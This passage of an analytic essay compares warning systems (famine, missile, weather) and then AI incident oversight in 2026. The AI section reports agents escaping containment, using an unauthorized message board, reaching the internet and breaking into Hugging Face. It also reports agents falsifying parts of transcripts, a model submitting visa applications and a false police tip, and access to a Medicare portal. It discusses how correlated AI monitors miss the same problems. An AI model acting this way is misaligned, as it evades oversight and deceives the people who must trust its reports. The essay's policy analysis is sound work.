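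USAID had not prevented publication, and the link to the report still worked several days later. A veto after publication is weaker than the Canadian kind because people have already read the warning and withdrawing it attracts attention. It could still affect the next alert if analysts begin to wonder what their funder will tolerate.

A month later, in January 2025, the new American administration froze foreign aid, and FEWS NET had to stop work because it depended on that one government for its money. This time the reports stopped without anyone having to object to a particular warning. FEWS NET's website went offline, and aid agencies lost its regular forecasts for about thirty countries and an archive of decades of data. The IPC lost one of its most capable members, whose analysis it often used. Some of FEWS NET's work resumed in the middle of 2025, but USAID closed that July.

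The IPC kept operating, and in August 2025, while FEWS NET was still recovering, it found famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. Israel rejected the finding but could not have it withdrawn. The overlap between the two systems was valuable because different governments had power over each. Sudan's government could obstruct the IPC's working group and Washington could shut down FEWS NET, but neither had that power over the other system.

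### What a veto does to redundancy

A government that pays for several monitors can lose most of the benefit if a single gatekeeper decides which warnings to pass on. Suppose each monitor notices 80 percent of real dangers, independently of the others, and a gatekeeper passes on 70 percent of true warnings. If there are two gatekeepers, they also decide independently.

| Arrangement | Real dangers that lead to a warning |
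|---|---|
| One monitor, free to publish | 80% |
| Two monitors behind the same gatekeeper | 67% |
| Two monitors, each with its own gatekeeper | 81% |
| Two monitors, both free to publish | 96% |

Two monitors behind one gatekeeper do worse than a single monitor that can issue warnings directly. Adding more monitors can never raise the figure above 70 percent. Giving each monitor its own gatekeeper, roughly as the famine systems did, recovers part of the loss if the gatekeepers want different things.

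Gatekeepers also stop false warnings, which is the reason for having them, but the table leaves this out. The Canadian managers and Lew both worried about a warning that sounded more certain than it was. A label can often address that worry. Bloodworth and colleagues, for example, proposed that GPHIN's products state how much analysis had gone into them. A lead office could also publish its disagreement beside another body's warning, so that readers would see both and there would be a record of who had been right. Where a false warning could itself start a panic or a war, a label may not be enough, and a gatekeeper is easier to defend.

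If a government wants a gatekeeper, it can limit the damage by treating silence as approval. For example, a draft could go out after two hours unless a named official refuses it in writing and gives a reason, which would make that official accountable for the refusal. Under that rule, the director general who stopped the Canadian alert would have had to leave the panel a written explanation. Refusals would also be easy to count, but the count would leave out warnings that discouraged analysts never drafted.

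If recipients wait for a lead body's declaration before acting, that body can hold up the response to other organizations' warnings even without a veto. FEWS NET and others began warning of a food crisis in Somalia in late 2010. Nobody stopped those warnings, but donors waited to send much of the aid until the UN declared a famine in July 2011. Researchers later estimated that about 258,000 people had died, by many accounts half of them before the declaration.

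## Missed warnings against false alarms: how several reports are combined

The donors who held back aid from Somalia until the UN declared a famine were in effect following a rule that FEWS NET's warning alone was not enough. Anyone who hears from several warning bodies needs a rule for which warnings are enough to act on. Many of the calculations that favour redundancy assume that a single alarm is enough, and their results change considerably if the recipient waits for a second.

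### Three rules for three units

Suppose three units watch for the same danger. Each detects 80 percent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of periods without danger. Their errors are independent, and a real danger arises in 1 percent of periods.

| Rule for acting | Real dangers detected | Quiet periods with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, no others | 80% | 10% | about 7% |
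| Any one of three | 99.2% | 27.1% | about 3.6% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | about 24% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% | about 84% |

Acting whenever any one of the three units raises an alarm catches almost every real danger, but 27 of every 28 alarms are false. Waiting for all three to agree makes an alarm believable but misses nearly half of the real dangers, far more than a single unit would. Only the majority rule, which requires alarms from at least two units, gives both fewer missed dangers and fewer false alarms than a single unit.

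Two units cannot keep both missed warnings and false alarms low. If a warning from either unit is enough, they detect 96 percent of dangers but raise false alarms in 19 percent of quiet periods. If both must agree, the figures are 64 and 1 percent. A third unit breaks the tie when the first two disagree, so it is worth more than the few extra dangers it catches would suggest.

The best rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Over 10,000 periods, 100 of which bring a real danger, a recipient who acts on any alarm misses about 1 danger and responds to about 2,680 false alarms. One who waits for two units misses about 10 and responds to about 280. Waiting for two is better unless a miss is more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm. Waiting for all three is better only if a miss is less than about 7 times as bad. If the danger arises in one period in 1,000 instead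 of one in 100, both thresholds rise about tenfold, because there are about ten times as many quiet periods per danger in which a false alarm can occur.

All three rules discard information, since the recipient learns only whether there is an alarm, not how many units raised it. The chance of a real danger is 84 percent if three units raise an alarm, 13 percent if two do, and about 0.4 percent if only one does. This last figure is lower than the 1 percent chance before anyone reported, because the silence of two units that usually detect a danger outweighs the alarm from the third. But their silence is evidence only if they were looking in the right place, so it is no reason to dismiss an analyst who has evidence that nobody else has seen.

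### Who can stop a launch

Landau's theory of redundancy dealt mainly with keeping a system working when some of its parts fail. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist Larry Heimann (1993) extended the theory to cover the opposite error as well, acting when one should have held back. He applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

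Engineers call parts serial if all of them must work and parallel if one is enough. Similarly, an organization is serial if every office must approve an action and parallel if any one office can approve it. Sah and Stiglitz call the first a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy.

These labels are easy to reverse in warning work. If three offices must all approve a shuttle launch, the structure is serial for launching but parallel for warnings, because any one office can stop the countdown. With the figures in the table, three such offices would stop 99 percent of unsafe launches but also delay 27 percent of safe ones. An agency with a flight schedule to keep will therefore be tempted to make the offices' vetoes merely advisory.

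Something similar happened the night before Challenger's last flight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers reversed it, and the senior officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. Another safety office that could only advise would have made NASA look more redundant, but the objection could still have failed in the same way.

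### Checking satellites against radar

A false warning of a nuclear attack could start a nuclear war, so the designers of the American missile-warning system used a second sensor largely to prevent false alarms. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars on the ground then tracked the missile itself, according to Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators to the Senate's Armed Services Committee. Natural events that give off similar heat should not appear on radar as missiles, but radars make their own mistakes. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an object falling from space as a missile fired from a submarine, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. A satellite would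 presumably have detected no burning motor.

Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in a million. Suppose also that satellites and radars each raise a false alarm one night in a thousand, independently of each other, and that neither would miss a real attack. If the satellites report missiles, the chance that they are real is about 0.1 percent. If the radars then report them too, the chance rises to about 50 percent, so a president who launched whenever both reported an attack would be wrong about half the time.

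If a crisis makes war a thousand times more likely on a given night, an alarm from the satellites alone puts the chance of an attack at 50 percent. A rule that is safe in quiet years can therefore be much too loose when leaders fear an attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts Scott Sagan's similar worry that officials might have reacted more dangerously to the American false alarms if these had come during a political confrontation or at the same moment as a Soviet missile test.

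When the military got an odd reading, duty officers first held a conference, and only the more alarming cases went further. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences held from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who joined | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers at the command posts | 147 |
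| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | 0 |

The duty officers thus held about seven routine conferences a day. The four threat assessments each had a different cause: the object over Oregon, a test program, a real Soviet training launch with an unusual trajectory, and a faulty computer chip. Comparing satellite and radar reports would have helped little with the training launch, because both would have correctly detected missiles and somebody would still have had to judge where they were going.

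### November 1979 and June 1980

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado that assessed missile threats. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. The sensors had detected no launches. All three command posts were looking at the output of one computer system, so their agreement added no evidence that the attack was real.

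The next failure was more confusing and probably less dangerous. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, then more eighteen seconds later. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still had bomber crews start their engines as a precaution. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen was blank at first, then showed 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly already landed. These numbers come from *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum to President Carter.

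Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern that a real attack would produce, and the screens at different posts showed different attacks. In November the screens had all shown the same attack because they shared a source, but in June the differences between them helped to expose the fault, much as Landau would have expected.

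The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that formatted NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was replacing some of those zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so its staff could not see the wrong numbers they were sending. Three days later the fault recurred, and SAC started its aircraft engines again.

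Until then, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming straight from the sensors. SAC had in effect moved from the first rule in the table to a stricter one. It could have defended the old rule, since starting engines on a false alarm does little harm compared with losing bombers on the ground. But each precaution can set off others. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Calling the conference automatically triggered further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

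Hart and Goldwater thought the people in the system had worked well, but asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with meaningless data on their screens. The officers might have spent the few minutes they had tracing the fault. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, wrote in 1981 that new procedures should prevent a repeat of the November and June errors. Brown had cautioned Carter that a different malfunction might produce another false alert.

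### What waiting costs

Confirmation takes time. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, the satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, while the older northern radars gave about 15. A president who waited for those radars could lose about half the time available. Missiles from a submarine near the coast would allow far less time and could destroy some of the radars and command posts. If a strict rule required both sensors to agree, an attacker could then block the warning by destroying one of them. So officers have to know whether a radar is working before they treat the lack of a report from it as evidence that there is no attack.

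A country that can survive a missed attack warning can wait longer before acting on an alarm. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, describes a trade-off between staying ready to use nuclear weapons on purpose and avoiding their use by accident. Some disarmament advocates would make it physically impossible to launch missiles within hours or days. Ford preferred to improve missile defences and build command systems that could survive a first strike, so that leaders would have less reason to launch before the warheads landed. A missed warning would then do less harm, which would justify requiring stronger evidence before believing an alarm. However, an adversary may see better missile defences as preparation for a first strike and become quicker to launch its own missiles.

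Hart and Goldwater also thought that splitting management of the warning equipment among four Air Force commands was bad for funding and coordination, and they wanted the defense secretary to look into putting it under one commander. But they wanted to keep the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding. Everyone they asked agreed with this separation, although they admitted that there had been little or no formal study of it. The reasoning seems sound, because a bomber commander who fears losing his planes on the ground has a strong reason to believe an alarm early, which makes him a poor judge of whether it is true.

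### One voice for the weather

Weather forecasters also combine many reports, but they do it before the public hears anything. They compare several computer models and often run each one dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions. If a storm hits the city in 30 of 100 runs, they can estimate the chance of a hit at roughly 30 percent. One national office then decides whether to issue a warning. Tsunami warnings in the Indian Ocean are organized in a similar way, with redundant assessments and a single lead body that warns the public.

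The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is the United Nations agency to which national weather services belong. Its 2001 guidelines called for a "single authoritative source" of warnings in severe weather. People who hear conflicting forecasts may not know whether the storm will reach them or what to do, and they lose time finding out. Emergency services also need to plan on the same forecast the public has heard. The guidelines add that people who see the national service's name on forecasts learn what it does and become more willing to pay for it, which benefits WMO's members at least as much as the public.

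The agency's examples are less one-sided than its conclusion. In Zagreb, a single source of warnings would have helped. Local broadcasters turned an official forecast of occasional gusts into warnings of damaging wind every half hour. Schools closed, anxious people jammed the roads on their way home, and no severe wind came. The public then blamed the weather service, although its forecast had been right.

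In December 1995, a private forecasting company told the operators of oil rigs off northern Australia that a tropical low might become a cyclone, and the operators flew their workers to Darwin. A newspaper there reported that a cyclone was expected within about a day. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology thought the low unlikely to develop so quickly or to affect the city. WMO treats this as a case of conflicting information, but the company and the bureau could both have been right to advise as they did. A rig's crew cannot escape if the storm arrives, so the operator should evacuate them on much weaker evidence than a city would need. The trouble started when the newspaper passed a warning meant for rig operators on to the public.

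A single organization can still contradict itself. The guidelines list ways this can happen in a weather service, for example when two of its offices disagree or when it publishes raw computer output beside its official forecast. Several speakers can also give one consistent message. When Hurricane Hugo approached Puerto Rico in 1989, three officials worked from the same forecast. The governor announced the threat on the radio and introduced the chief meteorologist, who described the storm's likely path. The emergency director then explained the evacuation.

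WMO has kept to this principle while private forecasts have multiplied. In June 2025 its executive council adopted an action plan on artificial intelligence in forecasting and upheld the national services as the "single authoritative voice" on warnings (WMO, 2025). That October its congress approved technical regulations intended to secure support for the services' role in national law, according to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025). WMO accepts, however, that several authorities will sometimes issue alerts in the same emergency, such as a flood that crosses boundaries. Its *Communicating for Life-saving Action* recommends that they all use the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format for the main facts. This makes the alerts easier to compare but does not resolve disagreements about whether to evacuate.

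The case for a single issuer of warnings is stronger for weather than for rarer dangers, because weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right, and outsiders can run their own models and complain. A single issuer of warnings about a rarer danger could be confidently wrong for decades.

### Repeated alarms

Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, had written after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

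Part of the problem is a lack of time. If each period in the first table is a week, acting on any alarm means responding about fourteen times a year, and only about one alarm every two years is real. The majority rule produces about two alarms a year. A conscientious official can investigate two alarms properly but may start to skim fourteen, even if she still believes any of them could be real.

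False alarms can also make people trust warnings less, which is usually called the "cry wolf" effect. The evidence for it is mixed. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described laboratory experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984) in which people threatened with an electric shock that never came showed less fear at the next threat. These experiments measured fear in a laboratory, which is quite different from behaviour in a storm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. The study allowed for other differences between the areas, but it may have missed some.

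Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found a much smaller effect in *Crying Wolf*. They surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 that had threatened South Carolina but came ashore in North Carolina. The earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated the next time. Both findings may be right. People can follow a hurricane on television for days and see it turn away, so a needless evacuation looks like a close call. A tornado warning covers a wide area for less than an hour, and most people under it see only rain, even when a tornado touches down a few miles away.

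A modest loss of trust can change which rule protects more people. Acting on any alarm detects 99.2 percent of dangers and the majority rule detects 89.6 percent, so the looser rule loses its advantage if its false alarms make people about 10 percent less likely to respond. Weather services partly avoid this choice by issuing warnings in grades. In the United States, a tornado watch means that conditions favour tornadoes, and a tornado warning means that someone has seen one or that radar indicates one. A hospital can start moving patients away from the windows during a watch, while most families wait for the warning.

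## Who warns about dangerous AI in 2026, and how independent they are

People who warn about dangerous AI depend heavily on the companies that build it for information. A weather service, by contrast, owns its radars, and anyone can check its forecasts against the weather. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers train and test their newest models for months before the public can use them. Governments worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into important computer systems, or that it could act in ways its developer neither intended nor noticed. The earliest signs would usually be in the developer's records, which nobody else can see unless the developer shares them or a law requires it to.

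### From the evidence to the decision

Two government institutes test models, mostly by agreement with the developers. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, belongs to the British science ministry. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. Both have examined some models before release, but neither can require a company to submit a model or stop it from releasing one. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, is the best-known evaluator outside government. Redwood Research and Apollo Research study whether models might deceive or work against their developers, and the security company Irregular runs hacking tests for several developers.

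The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Office. To enforce such duties, it has been able since August 2026 to demand information, test models itself, fine developers and, if necessary, restrict a model in the European market. A panel of independent scientists can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model is dangerous to Europe as a whole.

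U.S. states have gone further than the federal government. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how the state carries out the law to matter well beyond California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, or 24 in some cases, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will carry out the Act. The largest developers must also submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Tam, in *United States*, adds that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028 and that Connecticut protects whistleblowers. Members of Congress have proposed national rules on audits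 and incident reports, but none has become law.

| Who | What they see | What they may publish | What they can do about a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Everything their own systems record | Whatever they choose | Stop training, testing or releasing a model |
| UK institute and CAISI | Public models, and whatever else developers agree to share | Their findings, without developers' secrets | Advise ministers and developers |
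| EU AI Office | Incident reports, and information it demands under the AI Act | Its findings, without trade secrets | Fine a developer or restrict a model in the EU |
| METR and other outside evaluators | Public models, and whatever else developers agree to share | Their findings, often after the developer has reviewed them | Persuade |
| California and New York | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | In California, an anonymous yearly summary | Seek fines from developers that break the rules |

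This arrangement has considerable redundancy in judging evidence but very little in collecting it. At least half a dozen bodies can give an opinion on a new model, but most of them rely on what the developer provides, and international panels rely almost entirely on published research. As with monitors behind a single gatekeeper, adding evaluators cannot reveal dangers if developers withhold the evidence. Apart from the EU's Office, only the developer can quickly stop a dangerous model, and the developer has both the most evidence and the most to lose by believing it.

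### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 the American government began setting up something closer to a lead body. On 4 October, President Trump confirmed that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would head a new Super Intelligence Force, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Clayton holds the post that Congress created in 2004 to put the intelligence agencies under one head. He is a Wall Street lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He leads the Force with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

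The Force's charter requires it to review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the Force's 120 days from that date, so they would end on 12 February 2027.

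Michael got the job most relevant to warning. He is to design a way for developers to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of incidents, according to a White House account quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The Force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". David Sacks will lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's previous AI czar and still advises him.

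Officials have described incident reporting as compulsory, but apparently no rule requires it yet. On 9 October, after Anthropic had told the government about several incidents, the Force's leaders said that notification was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, pointed out that the statement gave no penalties for companies that failed to report. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its meeting six days later. The day after the meeting, NIST and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. On 17 October, Clayton used one of Anthropic's incidents to explain why the Force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop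 on the Beat’*.

Clayton has said that the FTC and the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department has since announced its own AI task force, which will be its main contact with Clayton's. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, when the department's task force asks them to, prosecutors should notify it before opening AI investigations. Such notice could stop two offices from pursuing the same case, but it could also become an approval step like the one that halted Canada's disease alerts.

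The most recent progress concerns companies' internal controls. AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, and officials met companies that had joined it on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as attending. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the end of January. The auditors will add another check inside the companies, where extra checks are most useful. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and no one has yet said whether an auditor who finds something alarming may tell anyone else.

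Trump founded the Force to keep the United States ahead in AI as well as to protect Americans, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". This is awkward for a warning organization, because the Force has to judge the danger while promoting the industry that may be causing it. Someone who has to do both can easily find reasons to wait for better evidence. The American missile-warning system, by contrast, separated the officers who judged whether an attack was under way from those who would respond. Still, nothing the Force has announced would let it stop other bodies from publishing a warning, so for now it looks more like a coordinator than a gatekeeper.

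State officials have not waited for federal action. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The next day, California published recommendations for new safety laws to close what it called a federal oversight "gap" (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). A company that loses control of a model in 2027 may therefore have to report it to the federal government, New York, California and the European Union, each with its own form and definition of an incident.

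### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed a break-in. The intruders were AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) that OpenAI had been testing. OpenAI did not yet know they had got out. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates OpenAI's own security alert to 19 July. OpenAI's staff connected their investigation to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

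OpenAI could have noticed sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and getting onto the internet when it was not supposed to. In early July, the agents' activity caused an internal system to fail, but the leaders who had it repaired did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and testing resumed. The FBI's Phoenix memo was similarly overlooked in 2001, also inside a single organization.

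Hugging Face could detect the attack without OpenAI's permission because it was looking at its own servers. Victims may be the most independent source of warning, but they can notice a danger only after it has reached them. Between 13 and 19 July the agents were active inside OpenAI's network, where no outsider could see them. If they had never affected another company, the public might have learned about them much later or not at all.

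Some victims also have little chance of noticing. During testing, one of Anthropic's models submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. They probably looked much like incomplete applications from people. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, told the department on 8 October and published a report the next day. Philadelphia's police separately said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

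OpenAI also took some time to report an incident in Australia. In June, its systems accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The company learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

| Who was affected | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mainly 10 to 13 July | 20 July | By 21 July |
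| Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September |
| US State Department | May and August | Late September | 8 October |

OpenAI told the government about the Medicare access between 10 and 40 days after learning of it, and may have taken even longer to notice it. Anthropic's May application went undetected for about four months and then unreported for perhaps two weeks. New York's 72-hour limit would shorten only the delay between detection and reporting, since companies cannot report incidents they have not detected.

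A strict deadline could discourage a company from searching its old records, since it can avoid the duty to report by not looking. Anthropic did publish the embarrassing incidents it had found, in the same month it filed to sell shares to the public. This is some evidence that a developer can be candid when candour could hurt its business, although a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose serious problems.

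The reporting laws did little to reveal the Hugging Face incident. Californian officials said it fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. California's law treats a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the law is a poor source of early warning. OpenAI did notify the EU's authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with one another. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

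GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, observes that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the victims of break-ins and government evaluators. Several kinds of organization each caught something, which offers some support for redundancy. But the list includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so it can't show how many others there were.

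### What the evaluators depend on

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outside evaluators access to a lot of evidence, but on OpenAI's terms. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, beginning on 29 July. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the conditions. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could cover. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited how many times METR could quote the agents' reasoning directly.

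OpenAI does not seem to have used these powers to hide the main findings. METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. When the investigators complained that what they had was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more evidence. But METR admitted that it relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and had worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators again. This affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, although it stood by its conclusions.

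METR has been admirably candid about this, but any evaluator in its position would face the same pressure. An organization that needs a developer's consent for its next investigation has a reason to be tactful in the current one. The British institute and CAISI also rely on voluntary access, so adding more evaluators on the same terms would mostly add more people with that incentive. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Searching the training data would have let METR check OpenAI's explanation of how the agents' behaviour developed during training, which it could not do in its August investigation.

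Evaluators with unrestricted access to a developer's records would still lack independent evidence, because they would all be reading the same records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. If one team missed a convincing falsification, a second team reading the same transcripts could miss it too, much as several American agencies unknowingly relied on the same source, Curveball.

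Laboratories and institutes also depend on shared tests. OpenAI was running a public set of hacking problems called ExploitGym when the attack on Hugging Face began. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems, and METR found that some had accidentally been made impossible to solve in the intended way. Any laboratory or institute that used the same problems would have inherited the same flaws, and if they all reported that a model had failed, they could all have been wrong about its abilities. The UK institute's free software for running tests, Inspect, has a similar drawback. It saves work and makes results easier to compare, but one programming error in it could affect many apparently separate evaluations.

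A contractor that misunderstands how to isolate a dangerous test can repeat the mistake at several competing companies. Tests involving Irregular were part of incidents at both Meta and Google, though Irregular did not necessarily cause either one, since each developer also had to set up and supervise its own systems. AI developers have no rule like the one that makes airlines use different people to maintain each engine, and there may be too few qualified contractors for such a rule to work.

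The pool of experts is also small. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became the UK institute's chief scientist. People who have built these systems are often the best at testing them, so excluding them would be foolish. But they may have learned the same assumptions about which dangers matter and how a dangerous model would behave. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested two new models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Working together made sensible use of scarce experts, but it produced something closer to one opinion than two independent ones.

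The evaluators are most independent of one another in their funding. British taxpayers fund the UK institute, the US Congress funds CAISI and the EU funds the AI Office. METR relies mostly on donations and accepted no fee from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. If one government closed its institute, as the US government closed the agency behind FEWS NET, the others could continue. But they could do little if developers stopped sharing unreleased models. Different governments had power over different famine monitors, whereas a single AI developer can limit what METR, CAISI and the UK institute all see of its models.

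### When AI checks AI

An AI company can produce far more records than people can read, so investigators increasingly use other AI models to read them. METR wrote that it had to "heavily delegate" its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI had given METR free access to its models for this work, so some of those agents were presumably built on models related to the ones under investigation. OpenAI also plans to spend much more on AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works and flag bad behaviour.

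An AI monitor that works constantly but misses a third of the problems is still far better than no monitor. But using several may help much less than their number suggests, because they may miss the same problems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree about 33 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

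Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. If that trend continues, AI monitors will become less independent of one another as they get better.

The 60 percent figure applies only to exam questions that both models got wrong. Spotting misbehaviour is a different task, so the share of the first monitor's misses that a second monitor also misses could be higher or lower. That share strongly affects how much a second monitor helps. If each of two monitors misses 10 percent of dangerous actions, 1 percent will get past both when their errors are independent, but 5 percent will when the second misses half of what the first missed. Using monitors from two companies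 would probably help, but Kim's results suggest that it would help less than one might expect.

After July, OpenAI used what it had learned from the attack to make its monitors better at catching similar behaviour, then searched old training records with them and found more of it. This is a reasonable way to investigate an incident, and it probably makes a repeat less likely, but it is little evidence that the monitors would recognize a new kind of danger. Developers that study the same attack and train their monitors on the same examples may also all miss the same dangers.

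### What the record cannot show

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can measure how independent these bodies are by counting the catastrophes they missed together. An inspector can still find out who pays each evaluator, who controls its access, which tests and AI tools it uses, and who may edit its reports. This information can reveal dependencies, such as METR's need for OpenAI's consent, but it isn't enough to calculate *b*, the share of misses that have a common cause.

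Smaller incidents provide some data, and a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake could help estimate how many incidents have been missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a developer searches its records and finds 40 incidents. An outside team searches the same records and finds 20, of which 10 are also on the developer's list. The developer found half of the outside team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at around 80. The two searches found 50 different incidents, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

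The method assumes that the two searches are independent, and they may not be. Suppose there are really 80 incidents, but both teams use similar AI monitors, and 18 of the 20 incidents the outside team finds are also on the developer's list. The same calculation now gives a total of about 44. The two teams have found 42 incidents between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about two when they had actually missed 38.

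## What each view recommends for AI warning: one lead body or several

Nobody can count the dangers that today's AI monitors are missing, so a government that wants to reorganize them has to rely largely on argument and on experience from other fields. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of international agreements on trade, climate and other subjects to consider whether one international organization should coordinate and oversee the rules for AI. That job is broader than warning, but several of their points also apply to warning.

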